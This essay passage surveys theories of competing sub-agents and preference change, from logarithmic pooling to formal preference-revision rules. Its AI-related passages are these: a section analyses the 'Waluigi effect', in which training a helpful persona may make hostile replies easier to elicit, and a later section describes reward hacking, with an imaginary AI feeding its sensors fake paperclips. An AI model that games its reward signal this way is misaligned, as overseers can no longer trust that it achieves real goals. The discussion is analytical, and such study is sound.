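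The result about two outcomes also depends on treating wants and predictions as the same. When Lee and colleagues let a part value outcomes differently from how it predicts them, all the parts can gain even with two outcomes. Suppose one part is nearly certain of the mountains but wants the city, and the other is nearly certain of the city but wants the mountains. Pooling them with equal weights gives each option a probability of one half, so both parts become more likely to get what they want.

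The theory also gives no way to identify an agent's parts from its behaviour. Suppose the woman goes to the mountains, the city and the sea with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She could consist of two equally weighted parts, one with probabilities of 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 and the other indifferent between the three. Or one part could have probabilities of 0.767, 0.184 and 0.049, and the other, which likes the sea best, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Lee and colleagues prove that any such agent can be divided into any number of different parts. Requiring every part to gain excludes some of these divisions, but if one division meets the requirement, slightly altered versions of it will too.

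Whether every part gains also depends on how finely one divides the agent. If one replaces a part with smaller parts that pool to the same probabilities, the whole behaves as before, but a smaller part can lose even though the original part gained. For instance, a woman may gain from joining a hard-working team while her desire to sleep loses.

### Opposed personas in language models

Lee and colleagues use the theory to explain the "Waluigi effect", which Nardo discussed in a 2023 post. The claim is that training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier for users to elicit hostile replies. "Luigi" stands for the helpful persona and "Waluigi" for its opposite.

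Suppose a model's reply can be helpful or hostile. Luigi gives a helpful reply a probability of 0.8, Waluigi gives it 0.2, and a neutral persona gives it 0.5. If their weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the pooled probability of a helpful reply is about 0.57. Now suppose training raises Luigi's weight to 0.4 without changing the model's behaviour. Waluigi's weight must then rise to 0.2 to cancel the effect, and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.4.

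But if the model had a second helpful persona, that persona could lose weight instead and Waluigi's weight could stay the same. The general inequality that Lee and colleagues prove allows for this. They also claim that if Waluigi is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise when the model's behaviour stays close enough to what it was. But the weights always add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no other persona loses any, Waluigi's weight has to fall. The conclusion does hold if the extra weight comes from personas that are exactly neutral towards Luigi, as in the example.

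Even then, giving Waluigi more weight does not make the model more hostile, because the theorem assumes that the model's overall behaviour has hardly changed. To explain why hostile replies become easier to elicit, one would also have to show that a prompt can shift the balance towards Waluigi more easily when Waluigi has more weight.

Lee and colleagues also prove a second theorem, that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of harmful replies more than strengthening Luigi alone, if both methods may change the model's behaviour by the same small amount. This works because a new persona gives the trainer another direction in which to push the model. The persona must differ from any combination of the existing ones in a way that bears on the harmful replies.

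The proof doesn't require the new persona to be hostile. A benevolent one that pushed in exactly the opposite direction would give the trainer the same extra control. The comparison also leaves out any drawback or danger of bringing out Waluigi.

These results are proofs about a mathematical model, and Lee and colleagues report no experiments. They describe the personas as convenient names for components of the model, which need not correspond to anything researchers could find inside a trained network.

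### One step at a time

Lee and colleagues analyse an agent at a single moment. A language model's probabilities depend on the text so far, so they may change with every word. The theory treats any internal state that might link one step to the next as part of the outcomes and does not model how that state changes. It also has no rule for how winning or losing affects a part's weight.

If the holiday-maker's parts and weights stayed the same for years, she would go to the mountains about once in 22 holidays. Her minor want would persist through the many holidays she spent elsewhere, but only because we assumed that her parts and weights didn't change.

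If one can divide an agent into parts that all gain, one can do the same for any agent that behaves almost identically. This is the closest result to a claim about persistence, but it does not establish that any particular want survives a small change in the agent, because the new parts generally differ a little from the old ones.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has a broader programme that includes change over time. He is a mentor at MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers. According to his MATS profile, *Richard Ngo*, he wants to build a theory of "coalitional agency", in highly abstract and exploratory work on how sub-agents combine into robust larger agents and how those larger agents change their sub-agents' values. Logarithmic pooling leaves out this change in values. One project he has supervised treats a person's past, present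 and future selves as players in a game with partly shared and partly conflicting interests, which resembles Ainslie's bargaining.

### Wants that compete for attention

Two blog posts written under Ngo's mentorship informally propose how the balance between wants might change. The later one, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, suggests that a situation gives each want a degree of "confidence", which acts as power over its competitors. In a supermarket, for example, Bob's veganism has most of the power. A want also gains power from salience, or how consistently it comes up in a person's thinking. Most wants are latent most of the time and become salient when something threatens them.

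On this view, Bob's guilt after eating the chicken is a bid for power by the want that lost. The guilt keeps that want in his mind and motivates him to satisfy it in some other way. This would explain why a losing want persists and why people make amends.

The post also suggests that dominant wants are those that are often visible and heavily weighted. That could explain why some wants keep winning, but the effect is the opposite of guilt's. Suppose two parts have equal weights in a logarithmic pool, and one gives an act a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The agent then performs the act half the time. If losing raises a part's weight from 0.5 to 0.6, its preferred option has a 61 per cent chance next time, and the two parts will tend to take turns. If each win instead adds 0.1 to the winner's weight, the winner's preferred option has a 61 per cent chance after one win, 71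 per cent after two and 79 per cent after three.

So guilt makes alternation more likely, while visibility makes entrenchment more likely, and the proposal has no rule for how strong each effect is. It therefore fits either result, as well as a third in which Bob decides his family matters less. *The Dynamics of Action* is less flexible because its equations require unmet wants to grow. The post presents its ideas as a guide to building a model and leaves open which situations trigger which wants.

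It also leaves open how the agent turns levels of confidence into action. The agent might pick one want at random, with more powerful wants more likely to be picked, or act on a weighted combination of wants. Lee and colleagues find that the first method, random choice, can never benefit every part. If an arrangement lasts only when the wants gain from it, this finding is a reason to prefer the second method.

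### The morning after

A commenter on the post gives a different reason why some wants win in the end. Suppose someone gets drunk at a party and feels terrible and unproductive the next morning. Her long-range want to be productive has an incentive to weaken her want to drink, perhaps by committing her not to drink in future. The want to drink cares only about the present, so it has no reason to resist restrictions on later evenings, and in theory the long-range want should eventually win.

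This explains which want wins by each want's time horizon, and it doesn't require the long-range want to be stronger at any particular moment. But if Ainslie is right, the want to drink will return whenever a drink is close, and the morning's commitment has to withstand that.

The commenter acknowledges that many people go on drinking and partying for years, and suggests that the want to drink may be hard to suppress because it is deeply ingrained and because advertising and social cues keep reinforcing it. The want may also stop being purely short-range, since someone who comes to see herself as the life of the party has a reason to protect her future parties.

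A short-sighted want can also damage a long-range one, even when that isn't its aim. A man who spends his savings on drink makes it harder to start the business he was planning. Only the long-range want has a reason to plan against its rival, but both can do lasting harm.

### Conflict as a guard against self-deception

The earlier post, *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, asks what inner conflict might be good for. An agent can only tell whether it has reached a goal from its perceptions, so it could satisfy itself by manipulating those perceptions instead of changing the world. AI researchers call this shortcut reward hacking. The post's example is Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Clippy could connect its sensors to a simple simulator that showed it an endless stream of paperclips, and then it would have no reason to make real ones.

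The post also gives the example of Alice, who wants to succeed. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel less successful, and instead applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. But she worries that her friend might think this is what a loser would do, and feels guilty enough to apply to the better one anyway. She now has two measures of success, her own feeling and her friend's opinion, and the conflict between them actually makes her more successful.

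Using two measures is a safeguard only if they fail in different ways. If Alice's friend admired anyone who got into any university, the friend's opinion would give her no reason to apply to the better one.

The measures also don't have to belong to competing parts. Suppose applying lowers Alice's own sense of success by 1 and raises her standing with her friend by 3. An undivided agent that added the two would apply every time. The post suggests that Alice might instead act on one measure at a time, chosen at random in proportion to how far she identifies with it. If she acts on her own feeling 60 per cent of the time, she will apply only 40 per cent of the time. One commenter asked whether two goals would have to fit into a single utility function anyway. In this example, combining the measures would protect her better than acting on one at a time.

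Competition between parts could even make self-deception worse. The post compares wants to memes, ideas that survive by getting people's attention and being passed on. A footnote describes an agent that adds the results of two calculations, each done by a separate part, and wants a high total. If one part overestimates its own result, it may persuade the agent to replace the other part with a copy of the one that overestimates. If parts survive by seeming useful, some will do well by producing the false evidence that the conflict was supposed to guard against.

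Another commenter objected that people deceive themselves quite often, and that when they don't, it is because they care about "doing the real thing". The post's author agreed that self-deception is the default and said the puzzle is why people don't take it to the point of death. The commenter replied that people don't want to, because they value having their inner measures roughly match the outside world.

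A want of that kind could protect an undivided person, so it is a serious rival to the conflict theory. But she also has to judge from the inside whether her measures match the world, so she could deceive herself about that too. The post's argument has the same gap, because Alice knows her friend's opinion only through her own perceptions.

### Bids, habits and protectors

Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, describes a mechanism, missing from the other proposals, for changing the balance between sub-agents. He starts from a model of the basal ganglia, a brain region closely involved in selecting actions. In this model, different brain systems submit bids for or against an action, and a successful bid inhibits the competing systems. If someone is eating in a restaurant and velociraptors burst through the window, the bid to run away quickly overcomes the bid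 to keep eating. This inhibition is close to the mutual inhibition in Revelle's equations.

Sotala adds that the bids have different weights, which depend partly on experience. Suppose a man checks his phone whenever he is bored and usually finds something interesting. Each small reward strengthens the habit, even after he concludes that he had better ideas when he let his mind wander. To change the habit, he might first practise noticing the urge and then turn his attention to pleasant sensations in his body. At first, the new response needs support from the part of him that plans. If it turns out to feel better than the phone, its bids gain weight until they can win without that support.

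In the model, the learned weights carry over from one choice to the next, so past rewards determine which wants keep winning. Shard theory gives a similar explanation. Sotala also explains why the man may keep checking his phone although he knows better. The phone has rewarded him many times and occasionally gives him a better idea, while the benefits of daydreaming are less certain. Sotala finds that even an old habit can change fairly fast when the benefits of a new behavior are clear and quick.

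Some habits persist even when their results no longer matter. Sotala quotes a 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues, which distinguishes choosing an action for its expected results from responding automatically to a cue. With practice, control tends to shift toward the automatic response. The review reports that rats under chronic stress become insensitive to changes in the value of what their actions bring them, so their behavior stays the same even though the want that would normally support it has changed. So when a person keeps doing the same thing, we can't be sure that any want has persisted too.

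Other sub-agents in Sotala's account exist to prevent a past disaster from happening again. He takes these "protectors" from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, and gives their bids especially high weights. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. As an adult, he has a protector that makes him agree to far too much, so he develops a second that keeps him away from anyone who might ask him for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

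This suggests how a want can maintain itself. As long as the first protector stops Eric from saying no, he cannot find out that saying no has become safe. Sotala thinks protectors can relax if a person revisits the original memories and sees that the danger has passed. One commenter doubted that other animals could do this and suggested that their fears simply fade. A rabbit that had nearly died in an open field might eventually find itself in a safe one, and repeated false alarms would gradually weaken its fear. Either way, the fear lasts until the animal gets new evidence, which avoidance delays.

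Sotala calls a group of sub-agents coherent if the person switches to a better strategy on becoming aware of it. He thinks people can do this when three conditions hold:

- The mind as a whole considers the new behavior sufficiently likely to be better.
- No sub-agent with a high weight blocks it.
- The person has enough slack in his or her life to try it out.

He concludes that *akrasia*, acting against one's better judgement, is disagreement between sub-agents. When a man keeps checking his phone though he knows he should stop, some of his sub-agents remain unconvinced, and his mind's overall judgement is that he should continue.

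This risks being true by definition. If the mind's overall judgement is whatever its weighted bids produce, then anything a person does is the mind's judgement, and no habit could be evidence against the theory. Sotala's claim about uncertainty is easier to test. An experimenter could ask people to take up the same new habit but make its benefits obvious to some and hard to detect for the rest. If the first group did not change faster, that would count against the theory.

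### Layers that change at different speeds

Active inference gives another possible reason why some wants outlast others. In its simplest form, active inference treats an agent's preferences as fixed expectations about what it will observe. For example, a person expects to be warm and acts to make that true. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* explains why these expectations should not adjust to experience. If they did, someone who was always cold would come to expect the cold, and so to prefer it, even if it was killing her.

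A commenter on that post replied that only the deepest expectations have to be fixed, such as those about body temperature. In versions of the theory with several layers, each layer makes predictions that work partly as preferences. The deeper layers change slowly and behave more like preferences, while the layers near the senses change quickly and behave more like beliefs. A woman might therefore always want to be warm, grow attached to a particular coat over several winters, and change her mind within minutes about whether the radiator is on. The second post accepts that lower-level preferences can change in such a theory.

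Suppose a fast layer loses half of an expectation with each day that contradicts it, and a slow layer loses 1 per cent. After ten such days, the fast layer keeps about 0.1 per cent of the expectation and the slow layer about 90 per cent. The slow want survives a long series of defeats, but only because we gave it a low rate of loss, which is the same weakness that Minsky's slow-changing agencies had.

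The layers do add something to the account of guilt. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* notes in a footnote that Bob's guilt can be restated as prediction error, the gap between what an agent expects and what it observes. As in Minsky's account of guilt, Bob can close the gap either by making amends or by changing what he expects of himself. He should tend to make amends if the expectation belongs to a slow layer, since he cannot change it quickly, and to lower his standards if it belongs to a fast one. The theory could then predict which of two losing wants would survive, provided one knew beforehand which layer each belonged to.

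We have an independent reason to expect a deep layer for body temperature, because animals that came to prefer a fatal temperature would have left few descendants. Bob's veganism has no such history. Unless researchers can measure the speed of a layer in some other way, they would have to use the persistence of his veganism as evidence that it lies deep.

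## Formal rules for revising a preference order

Philosophers and logicians have also studied how a ranking should change when someone alters one part of it, without mentioning sub-agents or competing wants. In *Preference change and conservatism* (2011), the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of a woman who ranks Afghan food above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese. After trying Afghan and Chinese food, she comes to prefer the Chinese.

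She can't simply add this preference to the others, because she would then prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi to Chinese and Chinese to Afghan, the kind of circle that cost the stamp collector her money. So she also has to change how she ranks Bangladeshi food against at least one of the others, although she has had no new experience of it.

### Four operations and a tie

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, gave a formal account of such changes in 1995. He adapted a logic of belief change known as AGM, after its authors Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In that logic, a person who accepts a new belief gives up no more of her old ones than consistency requires. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe the four operations on a ranking that Hansson distinguished:

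- **Revision:** the person gains a preference, as the woman does when she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan.
- **Contraction:** she loses a preference without gaining the opposite one.
- **Addition:** a new option becomes available, such as a Danish restaurant.
- **Subtraction:** an option disappears, for example because the Bangladeshi restaurant closes.

Contraction can also force further changes. If the woman merely stops preferring Afghan to Chinese, she can't go on preferring both Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, since those two preferences imply the one she dropped. Subtraction can remove this difficulty by taking out the Bangladeshi restaurant. She then has only one preference left, which she can reverse without changing any others.

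In the original case, three complete orders are consistent with her new preference.

| New order, best first | Old preferences that remain | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Bangladeshi over Chinese | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | None | 3 |

Hansson's rule is to choose the consistent order most similar to the old one. If we measure similarity by counting reversed comparisons, the rule excludes the order Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, and the other two orders tie.

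Another order joins the tie if she may leave some restaurants unranked. She could keep only her new preference for Chinese over Afghan and have no view about where Bangladeshi belongs. She would then lose three preferences and gain one, making four changes. Each of the other tied orders also involves four changes, with two preferences lost and two gained.

Hansson's model can break such ties. An experience can "loosen" some options, and preferences about those options then change before any others. If the woman's experience loosened only her view of Chinese food, she should move Chinese to the top and keep Afghan above Bangladeshi. If it loosened only her view of Afghan food, she should move Afghan to the bottom and keep Bangladeshi above Chinese. But she sampled both menus, so her views of both cuisines may be loose, in which case the tie remains.

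### Ranking the comparisons

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, break the tie by supposing that the woman ranks her comparisons. She may care more about keeping her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi than her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, or the other way round. They take the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested that people can understand conflicts among preferences by ranking the preferences themselves.

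Their procedure uses only comparisons between neighbours in the old order. The woman starts with her new preference and adds any of these comparisons that cannot form a circle with it. Then she works down her ranking of the remaining comparisons, adding each one unless it would complete a circle.

She starts with Chinese over Afghan. Suppose Afghan over Bangladeshi matters more to her than Bangladeshi over Chinese. She adds Afghan over Bangladeshi first, which gives the order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. She then leaves out Bangladeshi over Chinese because it would complete a circle. If Bangladeshi over Chinese matters more to her, she adds that first and ends up with Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. If the two comparisons matter equally, she has to add both or neither. Adding both would make a circle, so she keeps only Chinese over Afghan and leaves Bangladeshi unranked.

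Whether a comparison survives can depend on the new preferences as well as on its place in this ranking. Suppose there is also a Danish restaurant, which the woman originally ranks last. She cares most about keeping Afghan over Bangladeshi, then Bangladeshi over Chinese, then Chinese over Danish. If she comes to prefer Danish to Afghan, she keeps the first two comparisons and gives up the third. If she comes to prefer both Danish and Chinese to Afghan, she keeps Afghan over Bangladeshi and so has to give up Bangladeshi over Chinese. She then keeps Chinese over Danish, the comparison she cares about least, even though this change to her preferences is larger than the first.

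Haret and Wallner also prove the converse, that if a person's revisions satisfy four conditions, she revises as though she had a ranking of comparisons. An observer can work out the ranking from what she gives up. Two of the conditions have to exclude cases like the Danish one, where extra information rules out a combination of old preferences that she could otherwise have kept.

This is of limited use in explaining why wants persist. If an observer infers from the woman keeping Afghan over Bangladeshi that she cares more about that comparison, her caring more does not explain why she kept it. The inference is useful only if it predicts her other revisions. Haret and Wallner's conditions allow such predictions for revisions that start from the same order, but they give each order its own ranking of comparisons, with no rule connecting the ranking before a revision to the one after it. A comparison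 that she protects in one revision may therefore be unprotected in the next. The conditions also leave open where the ranking comes from. Two simple rankings are offered only as illustrations, one that treats all comparisons as equally important and one that favours those nearer the top of the old order.

### Why change as little as possible

Both procedures assume conservatism, the rule that changing one preference should alter the others only as much as consistency requires. As Grüne-Yanoff defines it, a person is justified in keeping a preference that fits with her others unless her reasons against it are at least as good as her reasons for it. He gives three arguments for conservatism.

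One argument is that revising preferences takes effort. A person who adopts a new preference has to work out which of her others it affects, and this becomes harder as the options multiply. Grüne-Yanoff's favourite lunch place has 23 items on its menu, which makes 253 pairs to compare. Then she has to live by the result. Grüne-Yanoff observes that people find it hard to give up preferences that come from appetite or addiction, and that these can go on influencing what people do even after they have committed to giving them up. This argument therefore relies on wants surviving after they lose to others. The formal models have no place for that, because in them a preference is gone as soon as the person revises her ranking.

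Another argument is that preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, so someone who has forgotten why she has a preference doesn't have to repeat the thinking behind it. Strohmaier and Messerli's example is a reader who has spent months on two long biographies before deciding which is better.

If this is the reason for conservatism, though, she should give some comparisons more weight than others. Suppose the woman came to prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi after fifty dinners, and Bangladeshi to Chinese after one. More reasoning went into the first preference, so she should keep it and adopt the order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. She can therefore rank her comparisons by how much reasoning went into them, which gives her the ranking that Haret and Wallner's procedure requires.

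Grüne-Yanoff also argues that preferences must be stable to serve their functions. They form part of a person's identity, and people check their long-range plans against what they currently prefer. If the woman's preferences changed needlessly, she could hardly plan next year's holidays. Like Bratman's argument for stable intentions, this explains why stability is useful but not what produces it.

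Strohmaier and Messerli point out that all three arguments work best if preferences are real mental states. If "she prefers Afghan" merely summarised what the woman orders, it would be hard to see why changing the preference would be a burden to her or how it could store her reasoning. A norm of conservatism therefore depends partly on facts about psychology.

### Bradley's rule for a change of taste

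The philosopher Richard Bradley starts from how desirable each option is, instead of from comparisons. He represents a person by two functions. One, *v*, gives the desirability of each prospect, and the other, *p*, gives its probability. When her tastes change but her beliefs don't, her new desirabilities, *v\**, are:

- *v\**(X) = *v*(X) + the sum over all *i* of [*v\**(Aᵢ) − *v*(Aᵢ)] × *p*(Aᵢ given X)

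Here the Aᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as having Afghan, Bangladeshi or Chinese food for dinner. The new desirability of X is the old one plus each change in the desirability of an Aᵢ, weighted by the probability of that Aᵢ if X happens. Suppose Chinese food becomes 4 units more desirable to the woman, and a street market offers it with probability 0.5. If the desirability of the other cuisines doesn't change, the market becomes 2 units more desirable.

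The rule applies only if her conditional preferences stay the same. If she preferred eating Chinese food at the market to eating it in a restaurant, she must still prefer that after Chinese food has become more attractive. Bradley therefore assumes one kind of persistence to work out the rest. He also proves that the general version of his rule, which allows beliefs to change too, fits any change of mind for some choice of the Aᵢ. So this version excludes no change of mind until one specifies which possibilities the change started from.

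The rule does not settle the restaurant case. Suppose we want to know the new desirability of Bangladeshi food, so X is having Bangladeshi. Given X, the probability of Bangladeshi is 1 and the probability of Afghan or Chinese is 0. The rule then reduces to the claim that the new desirability of Bangladeshi equals itself, which is true but unhelpful.

If her old desirabilities were 3 for Afghan, 2 for Bangladeshi and 1 for Chinese, Bradley's rule would let her raise Chinese to 5 and get the order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. It would also let her lower Afghan to 0.5 and get Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan, or swap the values of Afghan and Chinese and reverse all three comparisons.

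Grüne-Yanoff argues that the model is unrealistic because it starts with new desirabilities for every option, while people often notice only that one comparison has changed. He also thinks it leaves out an important process, the spread of a single reversal through the rest of the ranking.

A defender of Bradley could reply that the woman usually knows more than the example mentions. She has just sampled both menus, so she can probably tell whether the Chinese food was better than she remembered or the Afghan food was worse. Once she knows that Chinese rose by 4 and the others stayed where they were, her new order is settled. On this view, the tie comes from describing her experience only as a comparison between the two foods.

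In one of Grüne-Yanoff's cases, the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, so when the woman comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, she may have a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi too. He concludes that she should then reverse all three comparisons, and he admits that Hansson's model cannot easily represent such a reason. But a shared chef gives her no reason to put Bangladeshi above Afghan. The order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi fits her reason and reverses only two comparisons, so the shared chef breaks the tie without requiring her to reverse the third.

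Bradley's rule gives the same result if the Aᵢ are kinds of chef instead of kinds of food. Suppose meals by Pakistani chefs become 2.5 units less desirable. Afghan food falls from 3 to 0.5 and Bangladeshi food from 2 to −0.5, while Chinese food stays at 1. Afghan food remains above Bangladeshi food because the rule doesn't change her conditional preferences.

Grüne-Yanoff also objects that desirabilities cannot represent some gaps in a person's preferences. Suppose a woman prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but has never compared Afghan with Chinese. She comes to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. She can accept both changes without giving up any other preference. Someone who also preferred Afghan to Chinese at the start would now have circular preferences and would have to drop one. Desirabilities can't represent this difference between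 the two women because they are numbers, and if Afghan's number is above Bangladeshi's and Bangladeshi's is above Chinese's, then Afghan's is above Chinese's. However, only a theorist who allows intransitive preferences can draw this distinction, and many would count the intransitivity as a defect in the woman, not in Bradley's model.

He also objects that Bradley has no measure of how similar two sets of desirabilities are, and that the obvious measures can mislead. One measure counts the options whose desirability changes. With four restaurants, moving Afghan from first place to last changes only one option's desirability, yet it reverses three comparisons when two would have been enough. Another measure adds up the sizes of the changes. If the restaurants in first, second and third place always have desirabilities of 3, 2 and 1, each of the woman's three possible orders involves a total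 change of 4, so on this measure she has no reason to avoid the order that reverses every comparison.

Grüne-Yanoff takes this to favour counting comparisons. But small changes in desirability can reverse many comparisons. If Afghan falls from 3 to 1.9 and Chinese rises from 1 to 2.1, all three of the woman's comparisons reverse, although neither cuisine's desirability changes by much more than 1. The order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi reverses only two comparisons, but if she changes her opinion of Chinese alone, she has to raise it by more than 2 to get there. Which revision disturbs her less depends on whether her mind stores comparisons or how desirable she finds each cuisine. Grüne-Yanoff says that each measure based on desirability is most plausible if what it measures is psychologically real.

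He also grants that Bradley's model, unlike Hansson's, represents how strongly a person wants things and how her wants depend on her beliefs. A theorist could use Bradley's rule when the source of a change is known and Hansson's when only the new comparison is known.

### Changing a preference because it pays

Conservatism gives a person reasons to keep her preferences. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), Duncan Macintosh argues that she may also have a reason to give up even a preference that is consistent with her others, because having a different one would get her more of what she wants now.

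Suppose a man has many marbles, and a boy has none and wants as many as possible. Tired of guarding them, the man offers the boy five if he comes to want exactly five. If the boy keeps his original want, he gets nothing. He therefore gets more marbles by giving up his want for as many as possible. Macintosh concludes that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to bring about what the agent currently prefers.

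Macintosh applies this to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which the woman is paid for intending to drink the toxin but has no reason to actually drink it. In his view, she should come to prefer drinking it, and then she can easily intend to. His test also implies that the new preference should last. Once she prefers drinking, going back to her old preference would make her less likely to drink, so by her new preferences she has no reason to go back.

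This derives persistence, because it gives an agent a reason to keep a preference when having it serves the preference's own aim. But it is a claim about what a rational agent should do. Macintosh thinks people's preferences would change automatically if they saw the advantage of changing them, much as beliefs change with new evidence. Williams's comparison of desires with beliefs gives reason to doubt this, since discovering that a desire will go unsatisfied does not in itself tend to weaken it. If preferences don't change automatically, Macintosh suggests, people could change them by taking a pill, undergoing hypnotherapy or choosing different company.

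The boy must also stop wanting more marbles. If he sincerely wants exactly five on Monday but wants more again on Tuesday, the man will have to start guarding the rest again. Macintosh argues that the boy should change his preference, but this would be hard if wants persist after losing out to other wants.

One objection is that the new preference may make the person miserable. Suppose a rich friend will treat the woman to a year of Afghan dinners if she comes to prefer Chinese. By Macintosh's test she should accept, and spend the year wishing she were eating something else. Macintosh replies that she has to decide by the preferences she has now. A young man who wants to spend his money on films may know that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house, but he can't choose by both rankings at once. If he cares about what he will want at fifty, that concern is one of his present preferences.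 This reply doesn't address whether someone should combine the preferences of earlier and later selves.

Others might object that a want cannot be satisfied once it has gone. Macintosh answers with the example of life insurance. People buy it to provide for their families after they die, when they will no longer want anything, and nobody thinks this is irrational. They want their families to be secure, and that doesn't require them to still be around wanting it.

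He also considers the idea that a person simply is her current preferences, so that changing them would replace her with someone else. He answers that this depends on how the change comes about. She remains the same person if she reasons her way from her old preferences to new ones, just as she does when evidence changes her beliefs. But if someone rewires her brain against her will, the result may be a different person, even if the new preferences are exactly the same.

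Whether Macintosh disagrees with conservatism depends on what counts as a reason against a preference. Grüne-Yanoff's principle lets the boy change his preference if the offer of five marbles is a reason for him not to want more, but not if only facts about marbles count as reasons.

### Whether competing wants could rank the comparisons

These rules prescribe that preferences should persist, whereas theories of competing wants try to explain what causes them to persist. The rules also don't specify where a new preference comes from or what makes some comparisons more important to keep than others, and such theories might explain both. A new preference could come from an experience or even a choice, since experiments have found that choosing something modestly raises people's opinion of it.

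Franz Dietrich and Christian List derive preferences from motivating reasons. In *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), they propose that options have many features, only some of which motivate a person at a given time, and that her preferences can change when different features start to motivate her. In the later version that Strohmaier and Messerli describe, the person also has a fixed ranking of sets of features, and she prefers the option whose currently motivating features form the higher-ranked set.

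Suppose the Afghan restaurant is nearby and its food is mild, the Bangladeshi restaurant is nearby but its food isn't mild, and the Chinese restaurant has neither feature. The woman cares about both features and, for simplicity, ranks sets of them by adding up numbers, with 5 for being nearby and 2 for being mild. Afghan scores 7, Bangladeshi 5 and Chinese 0, which gives her original order.

Now she starts to care about vegetables, which only the Chinese restaurant serves in quantity, and gives them a weight of 8. Chinese rises to 8, and her new order is Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If she instead starts to mind noise, which only the Afghan restaurant has, and gives it a weight of −8, Afghan falls to −1 and her new order is Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. Either way she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, and there is no tie, because the reason for the change determines what happens to the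 other comparisons.

One could use the weights to rank the comparisons instead. Afghan beats Bangladeshi by 2, and Bangladeshi beats Chinese by 5, so the second comparison is stronger. Haret and Wallner's procedure would then keep it and give the order Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. That order is right if she has started to mind noise but wrong if she has started to care about vegetables.

The strengths are still useful to someone who doesn't know why she changed. Suppose the gap of 7 between Afghan and Chinese has only just closed, and every way of dividing those 7 units between a fall for Afghan and a rise for Chinese is equally likely. Bangladeshi stays above Chinese if Chinese has risen by less than 5, which has a probability of 5/7. The stronger comparison is therefore more likely to hold, but someone who knew the want behind the change wouldn't need to rely on probabilities.

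List has suggested another measure, which Strohmaier and Messerli mention in a footnote. It counts a preference as robust if it persists across many changes in what motivates the person. If the possible motives are being nearby, mildness and vegetables, she might have any of eight combinations of them. She prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi in four combinations and Bangladeshi to Chinese in two. Keeping the more robust preference gives the order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, which is correct if vegetables caused the change. If noise replaces vegetables as a possible motive, she has the first preference in two combinations and the second in four, and keeping the more robust one again gives the correct order.

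This does better than the strengths did, but it depends on which motives one counts as possible. If both vegetables and noise are on the list, each comparison holds in four of the sixteen combinations, so the comparisons are tied again. Two small examples also don't show that the measure would work in general.

Dietrich and List's theory is a limited source of such rankings. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student who ranks every set of features that includes a lot of mathematics below having no motivating features. If physics involves a lot of mathematics and medicine doesn't, no change in what motivates her can make her prefer physics, yet people sometimes come to love mathematics. Her ranking of sets would have to change to allow for this, but the theory holds it fixed. That ranking is itself much like a preference, so the theory explains why her preferences between courses persist or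 change by assuming that a deeper preference never changes.

Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that the strength of a preference determines how well it lasts. They describe two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both witness a patient's tragic death, which teaches neither of them anything new. Doyle then switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli's explanation is that Paris is more committed to her preference, meaning that it would take a more intense experience to overturn it.

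The formal rules don't specify what commitment is. It may be a separate mental state that protects a preference, as packaging protects a porcelain plate. Or it may be only the preference's own resistance to change, as when a plate is hard to break. In that case, saying that Paris was more committed describes what happened without explaining it, unless someone can measure her commitment beforehand.

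In Dietrich and List's theory, a losing want can survive a change in the ranking, which revision rules cannot represent. When the woman starts to mind noise, Afghan drops to the bottom of her order, but she still cares about mild food near home. If the Afghan restaurant became quiet, she would put it first again. Someone who had only revised her ranking by Hansson's rule would have no remaining reason to move it back up. But the woman still cares about mild food only because the example keeps it among her motives, and the theory has no rule for which motives last.

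## Working out what a divided agent really wants

Dietrich and List start from what motivates a person and derive her preferences. An observer usually has to work backward from what she does to what she wants. Suppose a traveler picks hotel A over hotel B, B over C, and C over A, and picks A when all three have rooms. No single ranking fits these choices, because they form a circle. But they could come from several sub-agents, which economists call "selves", each with its own complete ranking.

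### Different selves behind the same choices

ABC stands for a self that ranks A first, B second and C last. Three selves with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce the circle by majority vote. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. When all three hotels have rooms, each self votes for a different one, so giving the first self slightly more weight is enough to make her pick A.

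Other explanations fit the same four choices equally well.

| Selves | How she decides |
|---|---|
| ABC (34%), BCA (33%), CAB (33%) | She picks the available hotel that the largest share of her selves likes best |
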